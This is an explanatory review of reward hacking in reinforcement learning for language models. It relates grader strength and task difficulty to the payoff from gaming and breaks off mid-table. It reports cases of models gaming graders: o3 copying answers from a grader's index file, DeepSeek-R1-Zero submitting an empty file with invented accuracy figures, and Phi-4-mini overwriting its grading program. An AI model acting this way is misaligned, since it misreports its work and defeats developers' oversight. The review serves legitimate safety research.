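# Grader strength, task difficulty and when gaming the reward pays

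## Graders, difficulty and the claim that connects them

Reinforcement learning trains an AI model by having it attempt tasks, scoring the attempts, and adjusting the model to do more of what scored well. Developers use it to teach large language models mathematics, programming and, increasingly, open-ended work such as answering medical questions. Nobody can read millions of attempts, so the score usually comes from an automatic grader. This can be a set of software tests, a comparison with an answer key, a proof checker, or a second language model with marking instructions. Research papers often call the grader a verifier or a judge.

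The grader is an imperfect stand-in for what the developers want, so a model sometimes earns the score without doing the task. Most papers call this reward hacking; a shorter name is gaming. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero (2026) describes it as a high-scoring strategy that the developers neither expected nor wanted.

### From an attempt to a reward

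Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of grader errors, describe the usual training loop. The model under training, called the policy, writes a group of answers to one task, say eight. The grader gives each answer a reward, in the simplest case 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The algorithm then works out how far each reward $r_i$ lies above or below the group's average, in units of the group's spread:

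$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

The method shifts the policy towards answers with a positive $A_i$ and away from answers with a negative one. If two of the eight answers pass, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each pass gets an $A_i$ of about +1.7 and each fail about −0.6. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every $A_i$ is zero and the policy learns nothing from that task. The formula doesn't account for how an answer passed. As Gupta and Joshi note, the method amplifies whatever the grader accepts, including wrong answers.

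A coding task shows where the ones and zeros come from. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026), a paper by the Alibaba group that develops the Qwen models, describes a pipeline that makes such tasks from old bug fixes on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Each fix was submitted together with new tests. The pipeline separates the fix from the tests, restores the broken version of the project and gives the model the original bug report. A script runs the tests on the model's code and returns pass or fail. Before a task is used, the pipeline confirms that the tests fail on the broken code and pass on the human fix. Suppose, for example, that a calendar library rejects 29 February, and that the tests try this date in 2024 and 2028.

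A rubric grader is a language model that marks an answer against a written list of weighted criteria. It can grade answers to questions that have no test suite, such as medical ones. Suppose a user asks whether their father, who takes the blood thinner warfarin, can take ibuprofen for his back. An invented rubric for this question might give 4 points for warning that the combination raises the risk of bleeding, 3 for sending him to a doctor or pharmacist first, 1 for listing the signs of bleeding, and −2 for telling him to stop the warfarin on his own.

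*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) turns such marks into a reward by adding the weights of the good things present and the bad things absent, then dividing by the total weight. An answer that gives the warning and the referral, omits the signs and leaves the warfarin alone earns (4 + 3 + 2) / 10 = 0.9. Real rubrics are longer. In *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's AI-written answers to medical questions, a language model marked the median answer against 12 criteria, using a separate request for each.

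### Three ways to pass

Three different patches can pass the calendar tests. The first implements the real rule that leap years are divisible by four, except for century years not divisible by 400. This is an honest solution, an output that does what the task intends by permitted means. The second treats every fourth year as a leap year. This is an honest mistake that passes the tests because it is right for 2024 and 2028, and the tests never try 2100, where it is wrong. The third recognises the two test dates and returns the expected result for each without fixing the library.

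All three earn a reward of 1, but only the last is gaming. Gaming means getting the grader's approval without doing what the task intends, by a method that depends on the grader rather than on an attempt at the task. An exploit is one such method that works on a particular grader. The Qwen team makes a similar distinction between ordinary wrong passes, which arise passively from gaps in the tests, and reward hacking, in which the model actively uses a leak or a loophole.

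The line between gaming and an honest mistake is harder to draw in a training run than on paper. The update rewards the every-fourth-year patch as much as the correct one, and over many tasks a policy can drift towards code that is only as careful as the tests require, without any step that looks like cheating. Some exploits also produce good code. For example, a model with internet access can find the original repair on GitHub and copy it. Held-out tests, which check the same task but which the model never sees, would catch the patch with the two stored dates, and would also catch the every-fourth-year patch if they included the year 2100. The copied repair would pass, and researchers could detect the copying only from a record of what the model did, so a count of gaming depends on what they could observe.

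Grading with a rubric can fail in two ways. The marker may give the points for warning about bleeding to an answer that says only that the two drugs "can interact". Or it may mark every criterion correctly while the answer contains a dangerous falsehood that no criterion mentions. Mahmoud and colleagues distinguish marker failures from rubric failures because a better marker fixes only the first kind. A policy in training can gain reward from either kind, since its grader is the rubric and the marker together.

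### Grader strength

A grader's false-positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that it accepts, and its false-negative rate is the share of right outputs that it rejects. Gaming relies on false positives, so grader strength here means how rarely a grader accepts wrong outputs, including those selected or optimised to pass it. The definition includes these outputs because a grader that does well on ordinary mistakes can still do very badly on them.

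*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a case in mathematics where a policy gamed a grader that had been made more accurate. Hand-written matching rules rejected many correct answers in unusual notation, so the researchers had a small language model recheck the rejected answers. On a fixed set of these, fine-tuning raised the model's precision (the share of its acceptances that were right) from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall (the share of right answers that it accepted) from 0.49 to 0.62. The researchers then trained a policy against the fine-tuned model. For about 450 steps, the reward agreed with GPT-4o's scores, which served as an independent check. The reward then surged, and GPT-4o's scores for the same policy eventually fell steeply. The policy had learned to answer with a lone "{" or long stretches of gibberish, which the fine-tuned model accepted.

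The same model without the fine-tuning was probably not the stronger grader, even though it came through training unharmed. When Huang and colleagues fed it empty symbols directly, it accepted 23.6% of them, and they suspect that the policy was not good enough to find this weakness. Another grader, xVerify-3B, gives its verdict without first writing out any reasoning. It accepted 0.2% of the empty symbols and stayed in line with GPT-4o throughout training. It also scored better than the fine-tuned grader on ordinary answers, so a grader can be both accurate and strong, but measuring one does not establish the other.

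Training exposes grader errors that a test set misses, because a policy produces enormous numbers of answers and repeats the ones that are rewarded. A rare error becomes common if the policy can trigger it at will. Gupta and Joshi report a controlled arithmetic experiment in which the grader had a planted false positive tied to the word "python". Accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct grader. When a planted trigger worked only half the time, the policy never adopted it.

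Random errors are much less dangerous because they contain no pattern for the model to learn. In another study in the same review, researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions, and a Qwen model still scored 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. Tolerance varies between models (a Llama model collapsed at 30%), but the contrast with the "python" trigger is very large.

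*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) tracks the process more closely, because it uses a task whose true score a program can compute. The model had to name the factors behind an access-control decision. One deliberately weakened grader rewarded any list of factors sufficient to settle the decision, without penalizing superfluous ones. The policy learned to pad its lists, and one late answer cited eight factors when three were enough. The grader's reward reached 0.94 while the true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67. Random marking errors, by contrast, only made learning less effective. The weakened grader did harm in all ten replication runs, but the amount of harm varied considerably, and the models were small.

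Training against a grader searches for its weak points, even if nobody intends it to. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) describes optimisation against a learned grader as, mathematically, an adversarial attack on it. A grader's false-positive rate on ordinary wrong answers shows how it performs before that training begins.

### What is easy to check

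How strong a grader can be depends partly on the task. The generator-verifier gap is the difference between how hard it is to produce a good answer and how hard it is to recognise one. The gap is wide in sudoku, where solving a puzzle can take a lot of trial and error, but checking a solution only means confirming that every row, column and box contains each digit once and that the printed clues are still in place. The sudoku grader in *RLVE* (2025), a set of automatically generated training tasks, tests these constraints and needs no stored solution. Nobody has proved whether gaps of this kind are real or only reflect our ignorance of faster methods. This is the P versus NP question in computer science, which, as Scientific American's *The Math Mystery That Connects Sudoku, Flight Schedules and Protein Folding* explains, asks whether every problem whose solutions are quick to verify is also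 quick to solve.

A wide gap between how hard a task is to solve and how hard its answers are to check makes a strong grader possible, but the grader's strength still depends on how it is written. For example, a sudoku grader that doesn't compare answers with the printed clues will accept a single memorised grid as the answer to every puzzle.

The intuition from sudoku does not hold for large programs, although not everyone agrees. Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives the code behind a site like Instagram as an example of a wide gap, because a team of engineers needs years to write it and any layperson can quickly see whether it works. A layperson can see that photos load, but checking whether the site leaks passwords, or loses a message when two people press a button at once, takes a different sort of inspection.

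A sudoku solution can be checked completely by going through 27 groups of cells and the clues. A working program has to handle every input it might receive, and tests only sample those inputs. Wei acknowledges that some tasks take longer to check than to do, such as an essay that takes longer to fact-check than to write, and points out that preparing an answer key or a test suite with ample coverage makes each later check quick. Ample coverage is hard to achieve for a large program.

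The Qwen team argues that for coding agents, meaning models that work through a software project by reading files, running commands and editing code, checking a program is now harder than producing one. Models easily generate elaborate candidate programs. A specification for a whole project describes what the program should do but leaves most of the internals open, so a proper check might need hundreds of tests, and each implementation brings corner cases that no test author foresaw. A deeper problem is that the person who wants the program often cannot state everything they expect until a counterexample shows them what they left out. Any grader is a proxy for that person's intent, and training pushes the policy toward behavior that satisfies the proxy but not the intent. The team concludes that developers must keep rebuilding graders as models improve, because no fixed grader stays adequate.

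The team wants a grader to be scalable, faithful and robust. A scalable grader produces rewards efficiently enough for training. A faithful one rewards what the user really wanted rather than a narrow surrogate. A robust one remains reliable on varied and adversarial outputs, even as the policy trained against it keeps improving. According to the team, most graders have only two of these properties. Unit tests are scalable and fairly robust but check only a small part of what the user wants; language-model judges are scalable and faithful but open to exploitation; human experts are faithful and robust but far too slow.

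*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) sets similar conditions and finds graders that meet them only in formal domains (proof checkers, game rules and program execution). Program execution fits this list less well, because running a program shows only what it does on the inputs tried, and the Qwen team's difficulty is mostly with the inputs that weren't.

The argument explains persuasively why perfect graders for software are out of reach, but it goes too far in calling gaming an inevitable consequence of sustained optimisation against an imperfect objective. The team did see its own models exploit tests in training. However, Gupta and Joshi cite a run on short Python problems in which leaky tests kept rewarding wrong programs, and the amount of wrongly rewarded code did not grow over 800 steps. Gaming requires a flaw in the grader that the policy can reach, and presumably one that earns more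 reward than doing the work.

### The claim and its predictions

The claim under test is that gaming the reward is worthwhile when the grader is weak compared with the skill the task demands, because faking a pass is then easier than earning one. The Qwen team makes a slightly different comparison, between checking an answer and producing one. If the claim is right, a model should do little gaming on single-digit sums even when the grader is careless, because it can get the right answer with almost no effort.

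Difficulty in this claim means difficulty for a given model. Researchers usually measure it by the solve rate, the share of the model's honest attempts that succeed. This measure is imperfect because some tasks that look hard are actually broken. When the Qwen team sorted coding tasks by how often its model passed them, unclear instructions and mismatched tests were far more common among the tasks it never passed than among the others.

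If the claim is right, gaming should rise as tasks get harder under a fixed grader, and fall as the grader gets stronger on a fixed task. The prediction about harder tasks is more informative, because stronger graders could also reduce gaming if models game weak graders regardless of their own skill. But it is also easier to confirm by accident. Models fail more often on harder tasks, so if researchers mistake some plain failures or confusion for gaming, the measured rate will rise with difficulty even if no model is gaming. Training might also teach a model not to game even when gaming would earn more reward, so the incentive could exist without the behaviour.

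Experiments that vary task difficulty while keeping the grader fixed test the claim most directly. Training runs that replace a weak grader with a strong one test the other prediction, about grader strength, and audits show how weak the graders used in practice are. Formal proof is unusual in combining very hard tasks with a checker that is very hard to fool. Observations of released models come closest to ordinary use, but in those observations difficulty and grader strength tend to change together.

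Rogero found support in this literature for both predictions: models that don't game standard tasks may start gaming harder variants, and hardening generally reduces gaming. Hardening means changing a grader or its environment so that known exploits stop working. Rogero found mixed results on whether more capable models game more often. The claim doesn't clearly predict whether they will, because a more capable model needs an exploit less on any given task but is more likely to find one.

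## Why gaming can be the cheaper path: the theory

The claim under test compares two ways of earning the same reward, so it can be written as an inequality.

### Comparing the two paths

Take one task, one grader and one exploit. Let $s$ be the solve rate, the chance that an honest attempt succeeds, and let $a$ be the chance that the grader accepts the exploit. A pass earns 1 and a fail earns 0, so an honest attempt earns $s$ on average and an attempt with the exploit earns $a$. Each path also has a cost, $c_h$ for honest work and $c_g$ for gaming, in the same units as the reward. Gaming pays when

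$$a - c_g > s - c_h.$$

Suppose that honest work and the exploit take equal effort, and the grader accepts the exploit 30% of the time. On a task the model solves 80% of the time, the exploit earns less than honest work. On a task it solves 10% of the time, the exploit earns three times as much. If a better grader accepts the exploit only 2% of the time, honest work earns more again, even though the task is no easier. The claim's two predictions follow because a harder task lowers $s$ and a stronger grader lowers $a$.

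Penalties for effort can decide which strategy earns more when honest and gamed attempts are about equally likely to pass. If a penalty for long answers subtracts 0.15 from the reward for an honest attempt and 0.05 from the reward for a gamed one, then at $s = 0.35$ and $a = 0.3$ gaming earns 0.25 and honesty 0.20, even though the honest attempt is more likely to pass. Many training set-ups don't penalize effort, however. Effort then matters only because the model has a limited number of words or steps, and an honest solution that exceeds the limit fails.

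The inequality also assumes that the grader passes honest work exactly when it is correct. Rejecting correct answers lowers the expected reward for honest work, and accepting ordinary mistakes raises it. Suppose the solve rate is 10% and the grader accepts a quarter of the honest failures. An honest attempt then earns 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.325 on average, slightly more than the 0.3 from an exploit that works 30% of the time. Gaming earns more when the grader is more likely to accept the exploit than an honest attempt, so a grader that is lax about everything gives a model little reason to cheat.

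### Which passes training reinforces

A model in training does not need to know $s$ or $a$, or to choose between them. It only needs to produce the exploit now and then. If a fraction $e$ of its attempts use the exploit, the gamed share of all passes is

$$\frac{e\,a}{e\,a + (1-e)\,s}.$$

Suppose that 1% of attempts are exploits and the grader accepts 90% of them. About 1.5% of passes are then gamed on an easy task with a solve rate of 0.6, compared with about 65% on a hard task with a solve rate of 0.005. The model cheats equally often on both tasks, but on the hard one most of the attempts that training reinforces are exploits. If the grader accepted only 2% of exploits, the gamed share of passes on the hard task would fall to about 4%.

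Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a training method that scores each answer against its group, sharpens this effect. When a fraction $p$ of a group passes, each pass gets a standardised advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) describes this scaling as a source of instability when $p$ is small. In a group of 16 attempts with a single pass, that pass gets $\sqrt{15}$, or about 3.9, and each failure gets about −0.26. If the single pass is gamed and the 15 failures are honest, the update reinforces only the exploit. If 12 honest attempts also pass, the gamed pass and the 12 honest ones each get only about 0.5. Some versions of GRPO don't divide by the group's standard deviation. In those versions, the gamed pass gets 0.94 when it is the only pass and 0.19 when 12 honest attempts also pass, a ratio of five instead of eight.

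On hard problems, it is common for every attempt in a group to fail, and the policy learns nothing from such a group. In *Max Out GRPO Signal*, a model trained with the ordinary method solved only about 35% of a set of hard problems with 16 tries at each. With the numbers above and a solve rate of 0.005, about 80% of groups would contain no pass, and two thirds of the remaining groups would contain a gamed pass.

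*Kevin* (2025) trained models to write code for graphics processors, and its early 7-billion-parameter model kept copying the reference program. The paper's explanation is that when the model could not write a working program itself, the copies were probably the only attempts that earned a reward. The developers switched to a more capable 32-billion-parameter model, which still gamed some tasks.

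A rare behavior may fail to spread even when it has a big advantage. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) found that in formal theorem proving, GRPO mostly reinforced proofs that were already likely and largely ignored rare correct ones. A rare pass gets a large update, but these updates seldom happen. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) adds that updates with few successes are noisy because they depend on one or two samples. A rare exploit is therefore most likely to spread where it has little competition.

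Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive what this competition leads to in an idealised case. They treat each type of solution as a separate option with its own probability and follow the average effect of GRPO. If $b$ is the probability of a bad solution, it changes as

$$\frac{db}{dt} = -\eta\,[b(1-b)]^2\,(f_{\text{good}} - f_{\text{bad}}),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and each $f$ is the average advantage of that kind of solution. Bad solutions die out as long as good ones score better on average. Among several types of good solution, the type that was most common at the start eventually takes over.

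Training rewards an exploit that always passes as much as a correct solution, so by this result its starting frequency determines whether it wins out. An exploit that starts in 1% of attempts would lose to a correct method that starts in 60% of them and beat one that starts in 0.5%. Real networks are more complicated because practice on one task changes how the model handles others, and the result leaves this out by treating solutions as separate options.

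### When reward rises and correctness falls

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyses a whole population of responses that share the model's parameters. RLVR (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards) is the usual name for training against automatic graders. The paper's main assumptions are that the grader never changes, that it accepts every correct response, and that training follows the exact gradient of the expected reward, without sampling noise. Every response is then correct, wrong but accepted, or wrong and rejected. The wrong but accepted responses include gaming as well as honest mistakes, such as the patch that makes every fourth year a leap year.

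Let $p$ be the share of responses that the grader accepts and $q$ the share of accepted responses that are wrong. The average reward is $p$, and the share of correct responses is $p(1-q)$. Training of this kind never lowers $p$, but nothing in it controls $q$. Moya and colleagues prove that a run contains a stretch over which reward rises and correctness falls if and only if, at some moment,

$$p\,\dot q > (1-q)\,\dot p,$$

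where a dot marks the rate of change. The left side is the correctness lost as accepted responses shift towards wrong ones, and the right side is the correctness gained because more responses pass. Suppose that acceptance rises from 50% to 60% while the wrong share of accepted responses rises from 20% to 40%. The reward is up by ten points, and the share of correct responses has dropped from 40% to 36%.

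Their main result gives the condition under which $q$ grows. Let $v_G$, $v_H$ and $v_N$ be the directions in which the model's parameters must move to make correct, wrongly accepted and rejected responses more likely. The wrong share of accepted responses grows exactly when

$$(v_H - v_G)\cdot(v_G - v_N) + q\,\lVert v_H - v_G\rVert^2 > 0.$$

The term with $q$ is never negative. It arises because wrong responses influence the update in proportion to their share of the passes, so a large share favors further growth. The other term measures leakage. It is positive when the changes that favor correct responses over rejected ones also favor wrong passes over correct ones, which might happen if learning the expected answer format helped a guesser more than a solver. It can also be negative, and if it outweighs the term with $q$, the wrong share of accepted responses shrinks.

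Task difficulty affects $q$, although it does not appear in the condition itself. In the earlier example, the gamed share of passes was 1.5% on the easier task and 65% on the hard one, which would make the second term about 43 times larger on the hard task if the directions were the same. The directions probably differ between tasks, so the result does not prove that hard tasks cause gaming, but it does show how a larger starting share of gamed passes can lead to further growth in that share.

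Moya and colleagues varied the initial share of passing responses that were wrong in simple simulated choice problems. When that share was 10%, reward and correctness both improved. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout.

They also trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace a sequence of digits according to rules. The grader checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint in which those two were right and the others were wrong. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the grader accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% of the answers were correct. Because the researchers had first fine-tuned the model on a mixture in which 30% of the examples were wrong answers that the grader would accept, the experiment shows how an available exploit takes over but doesn't show how a model finds one.

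Moya and colleagues also prove that the training record cannot reveal the problem, because it would look the same if every accepted response were correct. A monitor that uses only the responses and the grader's verdicts therefore cannot be guaranteed to detect the errors, and a correction based on the same data cannot be guaranteed to remove wrong passes while keeping right ones. The theorem does not apply when other information is available, as when a person who knows the leap-year rule reads a patch. Accuracy improved greatly, to 95.2% of test answers, when the training also used the true correctness of a random quarter of accepted responses.

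### Effort that the grader does not measure

Economists studied a similar problem long before language models. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) consider an employee who divides attention between several activities, some of which the employer cannot measure well. They begin with the dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and clear writing. A footnote mentions a South Carolina teacher who gave students the answers to questions on a statewide test.

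In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the employee chooses a list of efforts $t$ at a private cost $C(t)$. The employer sees only the signals $\mu(t)$ with random error added, and pays a wage that rises with the signals at rates $\alpha$. The employee chooses the efforts that maximise expected pay minus cost, $\alpha^{T}\mu(t) - C(t)$. The inequality between gaming and honest work is the same comparison with only two options. The signals may also respond to activities the employer does not want, such as the manipulation of accounting figures, which Holmstrom and Milgrom mention.

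They find that when activities compete for a worker's attention, the employer should reward each one less strongly when the others are harder to measure. Sometimes the best contract is a fixed wage. A fixed wage has no useful equivalent in reinforcement learning, because a model can't learn from a reward that is the same for every attempt.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply this theory to AI models. They start from five axioms:

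- The quality of an output has at least two dimensions.
- The grader covers fewer dimensions than there are.
- The model's behavior responds to the grader.
- The model has a limited amount of effort to spend.
- When a model uses several tools, the number of quality dimensions grows with the number of pairs of tools, because tools can also go wrong in combination.

They also assume that extra effort on any dimension brings diminishing returns, and that the model behaves as if it maximised a weighted sum of the dimensions. Here $w_i$ is the true importance of dimension $i$, $r_i$ is the grader's weight on it, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is the degree to which the grader, rather than the developers' real aims, drives the model's behavior. A measured dimension has the effective weight $\lambda r_i + (1-\lambda)w_i$, while an unmeasured one has only $(1-\lambda)w_i$.

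Their main proposition is that the model never puts more effort into an unmeasured dimension than is ideal, normally puts in less, and leaves the developers worse off as a result. If two dimensions matter equally and quality in each grows with the square root of effort, the ideal split is half and half. If the grader sees only one of them and weights it correctly, that dimension gets 80% of the effort with $\lambda = 0.5$ and 55% with $\lambda = 0.1$. The proposition holds for any $\lambda$ above zero, so it proves that some distortion exists but not how large it is.

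This is weaker support for the claim than the paper's title suggests. In the model, effort on a measured dimension always produces real quality, so there is no way to fake a pass. The proposition describes only neglect of whatever the grader misses, as when code is only as careful as the tests require. It also implies nothing about harder tasks. Wang and Huang call reward hacking a structural equilibrium, but their proof concerns incomplete graders, not the balance between task difficulty and grader strength.

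Under the tool axiom, the share of quality dimensions that the grader covers falls towards zero as tools are added if spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools. Suppose that every pair of tools interacts and the developers run five checks per tool. Ten tools create 55 dimensions and get 50 checks, which cover 91% of the dimensions. Forty tools create 820 dimensions and get 200 checks, which cover 24%.

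Wang and Huang conclude that gaming grows without bound as tools multiply, but their argument requires distortion always to increase as coverage falls, and the main proposition they cite for this does not establish it. They also claim that a measured dimension gets too little effort whenever the ratio of its effective weight to its true weight is below 1. This fails in the two-dimension example with $\lambda = 0.5$, where cutting the grader's weight by a tenth gives a ratio of 0.95, yet the measured dimension still gets 78% of the effort, far more than its ideal half.

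They also conjecture, without a full proof, that a sufficiently capable model would spend part of its effort making its output harder to evaluate. This is in tension with the simple inequality, in which a more capable model has a higher solve rate and so less reason to cheat. The two could both be true, because capability can raise $a$ as well as $s$.

### Measuring the effort behind a pass

Testing this theory requires measuring how much work each path takes. Researchers can count an agent's tool calls. For written reasoning, length is an unreliable measure because a model can copy an answer and then write a page of plausible derivation for it.

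Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, measure how early in its reasoning a model could earn the reward. Their method, TRACE, cuts the reasoning off at several points, forces the model to answer at each one, and records the average reward. It then computes the area under the curve of reward against the share of the reasoning used. A model that has copied the answer can pass almost at once, so its area is larger than that of an honest solver, which usually cannot answer until near the end. TRACE labels an answer as gamed if its area exceeds the average for the model before training.

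The researchers tested TRACE on exploits they had planted. In mathematics, either the prompt contained the right answer disguised as a problem number, or the grader accepted any negative number. In programming, either the prompt contained a solution the model was told not to use, or the grader accepted any program containing the word "else". To find which answers were gamed, they swapped in a wrong hint or fixed the grader, then checked whether the answer still passed.

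The rival method was a monitor, a language model that read the reasoning for signs of cheating. The researchers compared the two by F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect detector. In one mathematics test, a single trained model answered questions with and without planted hints. TRACE scored close to 1.0, while the monitor levelled off near 0.7. In the programming version, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the monitor less than 0.1. When only part of the training data contained a flaw, TRACE still scored above 0.8 in mathematics. Sorting answers by their TRACE score also let a language model work out that the problem numbers revealed the answers.

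These results support the assumption that gaming takes less reasoning than solving, at least for exploits this simple. However, the length of the written reasoning changed in much the same way in gaming and honest models. The reward depended on passing, not brevity, so the gaming model passed more often without writing less. In these runs, gaming therefore earned more reward because $a$ was higher than $s$, and the cost terms probably mattered little.

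TRACE, a test for gaming, would miss an exploit that takes as much reasoning as the task. It is unreliable on multiple-choice questions, where a model can often guess the answer before it reasons. It can wrongly flag a model that keeps reasoning long after finding the answer, and a model that already cheats before training raises the threshold for flagging cheating. Wang and colleagues expect that a model trained to keep its TRACE score low would learn to hide its cheating until the end of its reasoning.

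### Exploits that training never finds

The inequality compares payoffs but does not account for whether the model ever tries the exploit. In Rad and colleagues' equations, a type of solution that starts with zero probability stays at zero, however high its reward would be.

The arithmetic experiment with the planted "python" trigger shows this in practice. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) reports that base models, which had no training in following instructions, learned to write fake Python output and collapsed. An instruction-tuned model under the same grader learned normally because it never wrote the word. In another experiment, described by Gupta and Joshi, researchers planted eight biases in a language-model judge. Policies exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 training steps, and never exploited the other two.

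An exploit can fade during training even if the model sometimes produces it. Egashira and colleagues tested many three-word trigger phrases, each of which guaranteed a pass. They also measured whether answers containing each phrase were better or worse than average before training. Two phrases that tended to appear in worse answers led to very different results. "Reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of the initial answers, and rewarding it drove the share of correct answers down to 2%. "Let me verify" appeared in 5.9%, and the model ended at 89% correct, close to normal, without adopting the phrase.

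The "python" trigger also gives the closest test of what happens as $a$ falls. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, 100% led to collapse, 80% made learning much slower but did not cause a complete collapse, and at 50% the policy never adopted the trigger. The models solved only about 20% of the problems at the start, so the inequality wrongly favors the exploit even at 50%.

The likely reason is that the solve rate can rise during training. A correct method earns 1 each time the model uses it, while an exploit that works half the time earns 0.5 on average. These models reached a solve rate of about 90% with a clean grader, so training had plenty of correct answers to reinforce. The solve rate that matters is therefore the one the model can reach before the exploit spreads. On a task where correct answers are too rare to learn from, that rate stays close to its starting value. Starting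 difficulty is therefore a poor guide to whether gaming pays in the middle of the range, but the argument that it pays on very hard tasks becomes stronger.

A grader can be weak without giving the policy an exploit to learn. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) describes the run on short Python problems in which wrongly rewarded code did not increase. One set of models trained against the original tests, about three per task, and another against roughly a hundred different tests per task. The original tests inflated the reward by 8.4 percentage points, yet after 400 steps the two sets of models differed by only 0.2 points on held-out tasks. In the largest category of wrong passes, all 55 programs were different, and none showed signs of a deliberate trick. The untrained models already made the same errors. The models were small and the tasks short, but the result fits the theory,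 since unrelated mistakes give the policy no single exploit to repeat.

### Dispositions against cheating

A model may know of an exploit and decline to use it because earlier training taught it not to cheat. This disposition lowers $e$ in the formula for the gamed share of passes. If it reduced exploits from 1% of attempts to 0.01%, the gamed share at a solve rate of 0.005 would fall from about 65% to about 2%, even though the exploit would still have a much higher expected reward than honest work.

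Training could weaken such a disposition, because each rare exploit that passes gets a large advantage and a long run offers many chances for one to occur. A disposition is safer if it keeps $e$ at zero, or if something else in the training penalises the exploit enough to reverse the inequality. Wang and Huang represent a disposition by a low $\lambda$, which they treat as fixed, but training against a flawed grader may well raise it.

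Earlier training can also make a model more likely to game the reward. Gupta and Joshi report a study in which researchers first trained six models on example solutions, only 1.2% of which contained gaming. During reinforcement learning, two of the six began gaming within 100 steps, and their true performance collapsed. Without the examples, two of eight models learned to game, and their true performance stopped improving but did not collapse. Llama-3.1-8B did not game even after training on the examples. The study tested few models, but the same reward did not produce the same behavior in all of them.

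### When difficulty changes the exploit or the grader

So far, a harder task has lowered $s$ without changing $a$. That is realistic for some exploits. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), the policy could overwrite the program that graded its code, which takes the same few lines whatever the problem. One model, Phi-4-mini, ended up gaming in 99.9% of its attempts on LeetCode problems. When it no longer had access to the grader, it solved 1.2% of the problems. According to Gupta and Joshi, policies in this experiment tried to overwrite the grader, failed and backed off, then tried again and succeeded, most readily when they rarely earned reward honestly.

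Other exploits get harder along with the task. *Countdown-Code* (2026) measured the share of passing solutions that were cheats on two sets of programming problems. The share was at most 14% on LeetCode, lower than on HumanEval, which is easier. The paper attributes this to cheating also being harder on the harder problems. If a harder task lowers the solve rate from 0.8 to 0.1 and the exploit's chance of success from 0.3 to 0.05, honest work earns more reward on average at both difficulty levels. Gaming should therefore rise with difficulty only if the solve rate falls faster than the exploit's chance of success.

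Making an exploit take more work may only delay models from learning it. Wang and colleagues replaced a leaked answer such as 12 with a sum such as 3 × 3 + 3, and made some of the sums longer. The models took more steps to learn the exploit when the sums were longer, but every run eventually reached nearly full reward. Even the longest sum was probably far easier than the original mathematics problem.

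Difficulty can also weaken the grader. Rad and colleagues expect tests to cover less of what matters as programming problems get harder. They show that this could lead training to make the model worse, which happens when the grader accepts a smaller share of correct answers than of wrong ones. They confirmed this tipping point by adding random errors to the grading of Python tasks, but the decline in test coverage is only their expectation.

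Gupta and Joshi cite measurements of a language-model grader that worked without an answer key. It rejected 68% of the wrong answers from weak models but only 17% of those from strong ones. It also rejected 0.6% of correct answers on the easiest quarter of the problems and 49% on the hardest quarter, which would nearly halve the reward for honest work on those hardest problems. Zhang cites a study of coding agents in which the gap between passing the checks and doing the job widened by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the size of the code.

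If the grader gets weaker as tasks get harder, gaming can increase both because the model is less likely to solve the task and because the grader is easier to fool. A simple comparison of easy and hard tasks cannot separate these effects, since a model that responded only to the grader's weaknesses would also game more on hard tasks.

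## Experiments that make the task harder and keep the grader fixed

A fair test of the difficulty prediction makes honest work harder without making cheating easier. Few experiments attempt this. The closest is a benchmark in which every task has a standard and a hard version, with the same opportunities to game the reward in both.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on four kinds of multi-step computer work: running a data pipeline, tracing a fault through server logs, speeding up a program, and rebuilding a dataset from scattered files. Each model worked in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment with a command line and a Python interpreter but no network. The instructions did not mention cheating or monitoring. A grader outside the sandbox recomputed the right answers, and a separate set of rules was used to check the record of commands and file accesses for gaming,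 so a run could be both correct and gamed.

In one log task, the model had to extract certain request identifiers from a 50 MB file. Doing this honestly took about eight tool calls (commands or programs that the model runs). In one run, OpenAI's o3 took two calls to list the contents of the task folder, find an index file belonging to the grader and copy the answers from it. In another task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero was supposed to train a small prediction model. It read the submission checker, saw that it never opened the model file, and submitted an empty file with invented accuracy figures.

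Thaman checked 50 flagged runs and 50 unflagged ones by hand and found three false alarms and no missed cases.

### The same exploits on longer tasks

The hard versions had two to ten times as much data, more decoys, tighter limits on time and memory, deliberately awkward inputs, stricter format rules and more hidden checks. The median honest solution took 12 tool calls on the standard versions and 23 on the hard ones. Gaming rose in all 13 models. The last column of the table is calculated, as explained below.

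| Model | Standard (%) | Hard (%) | Hard, if only length mattered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
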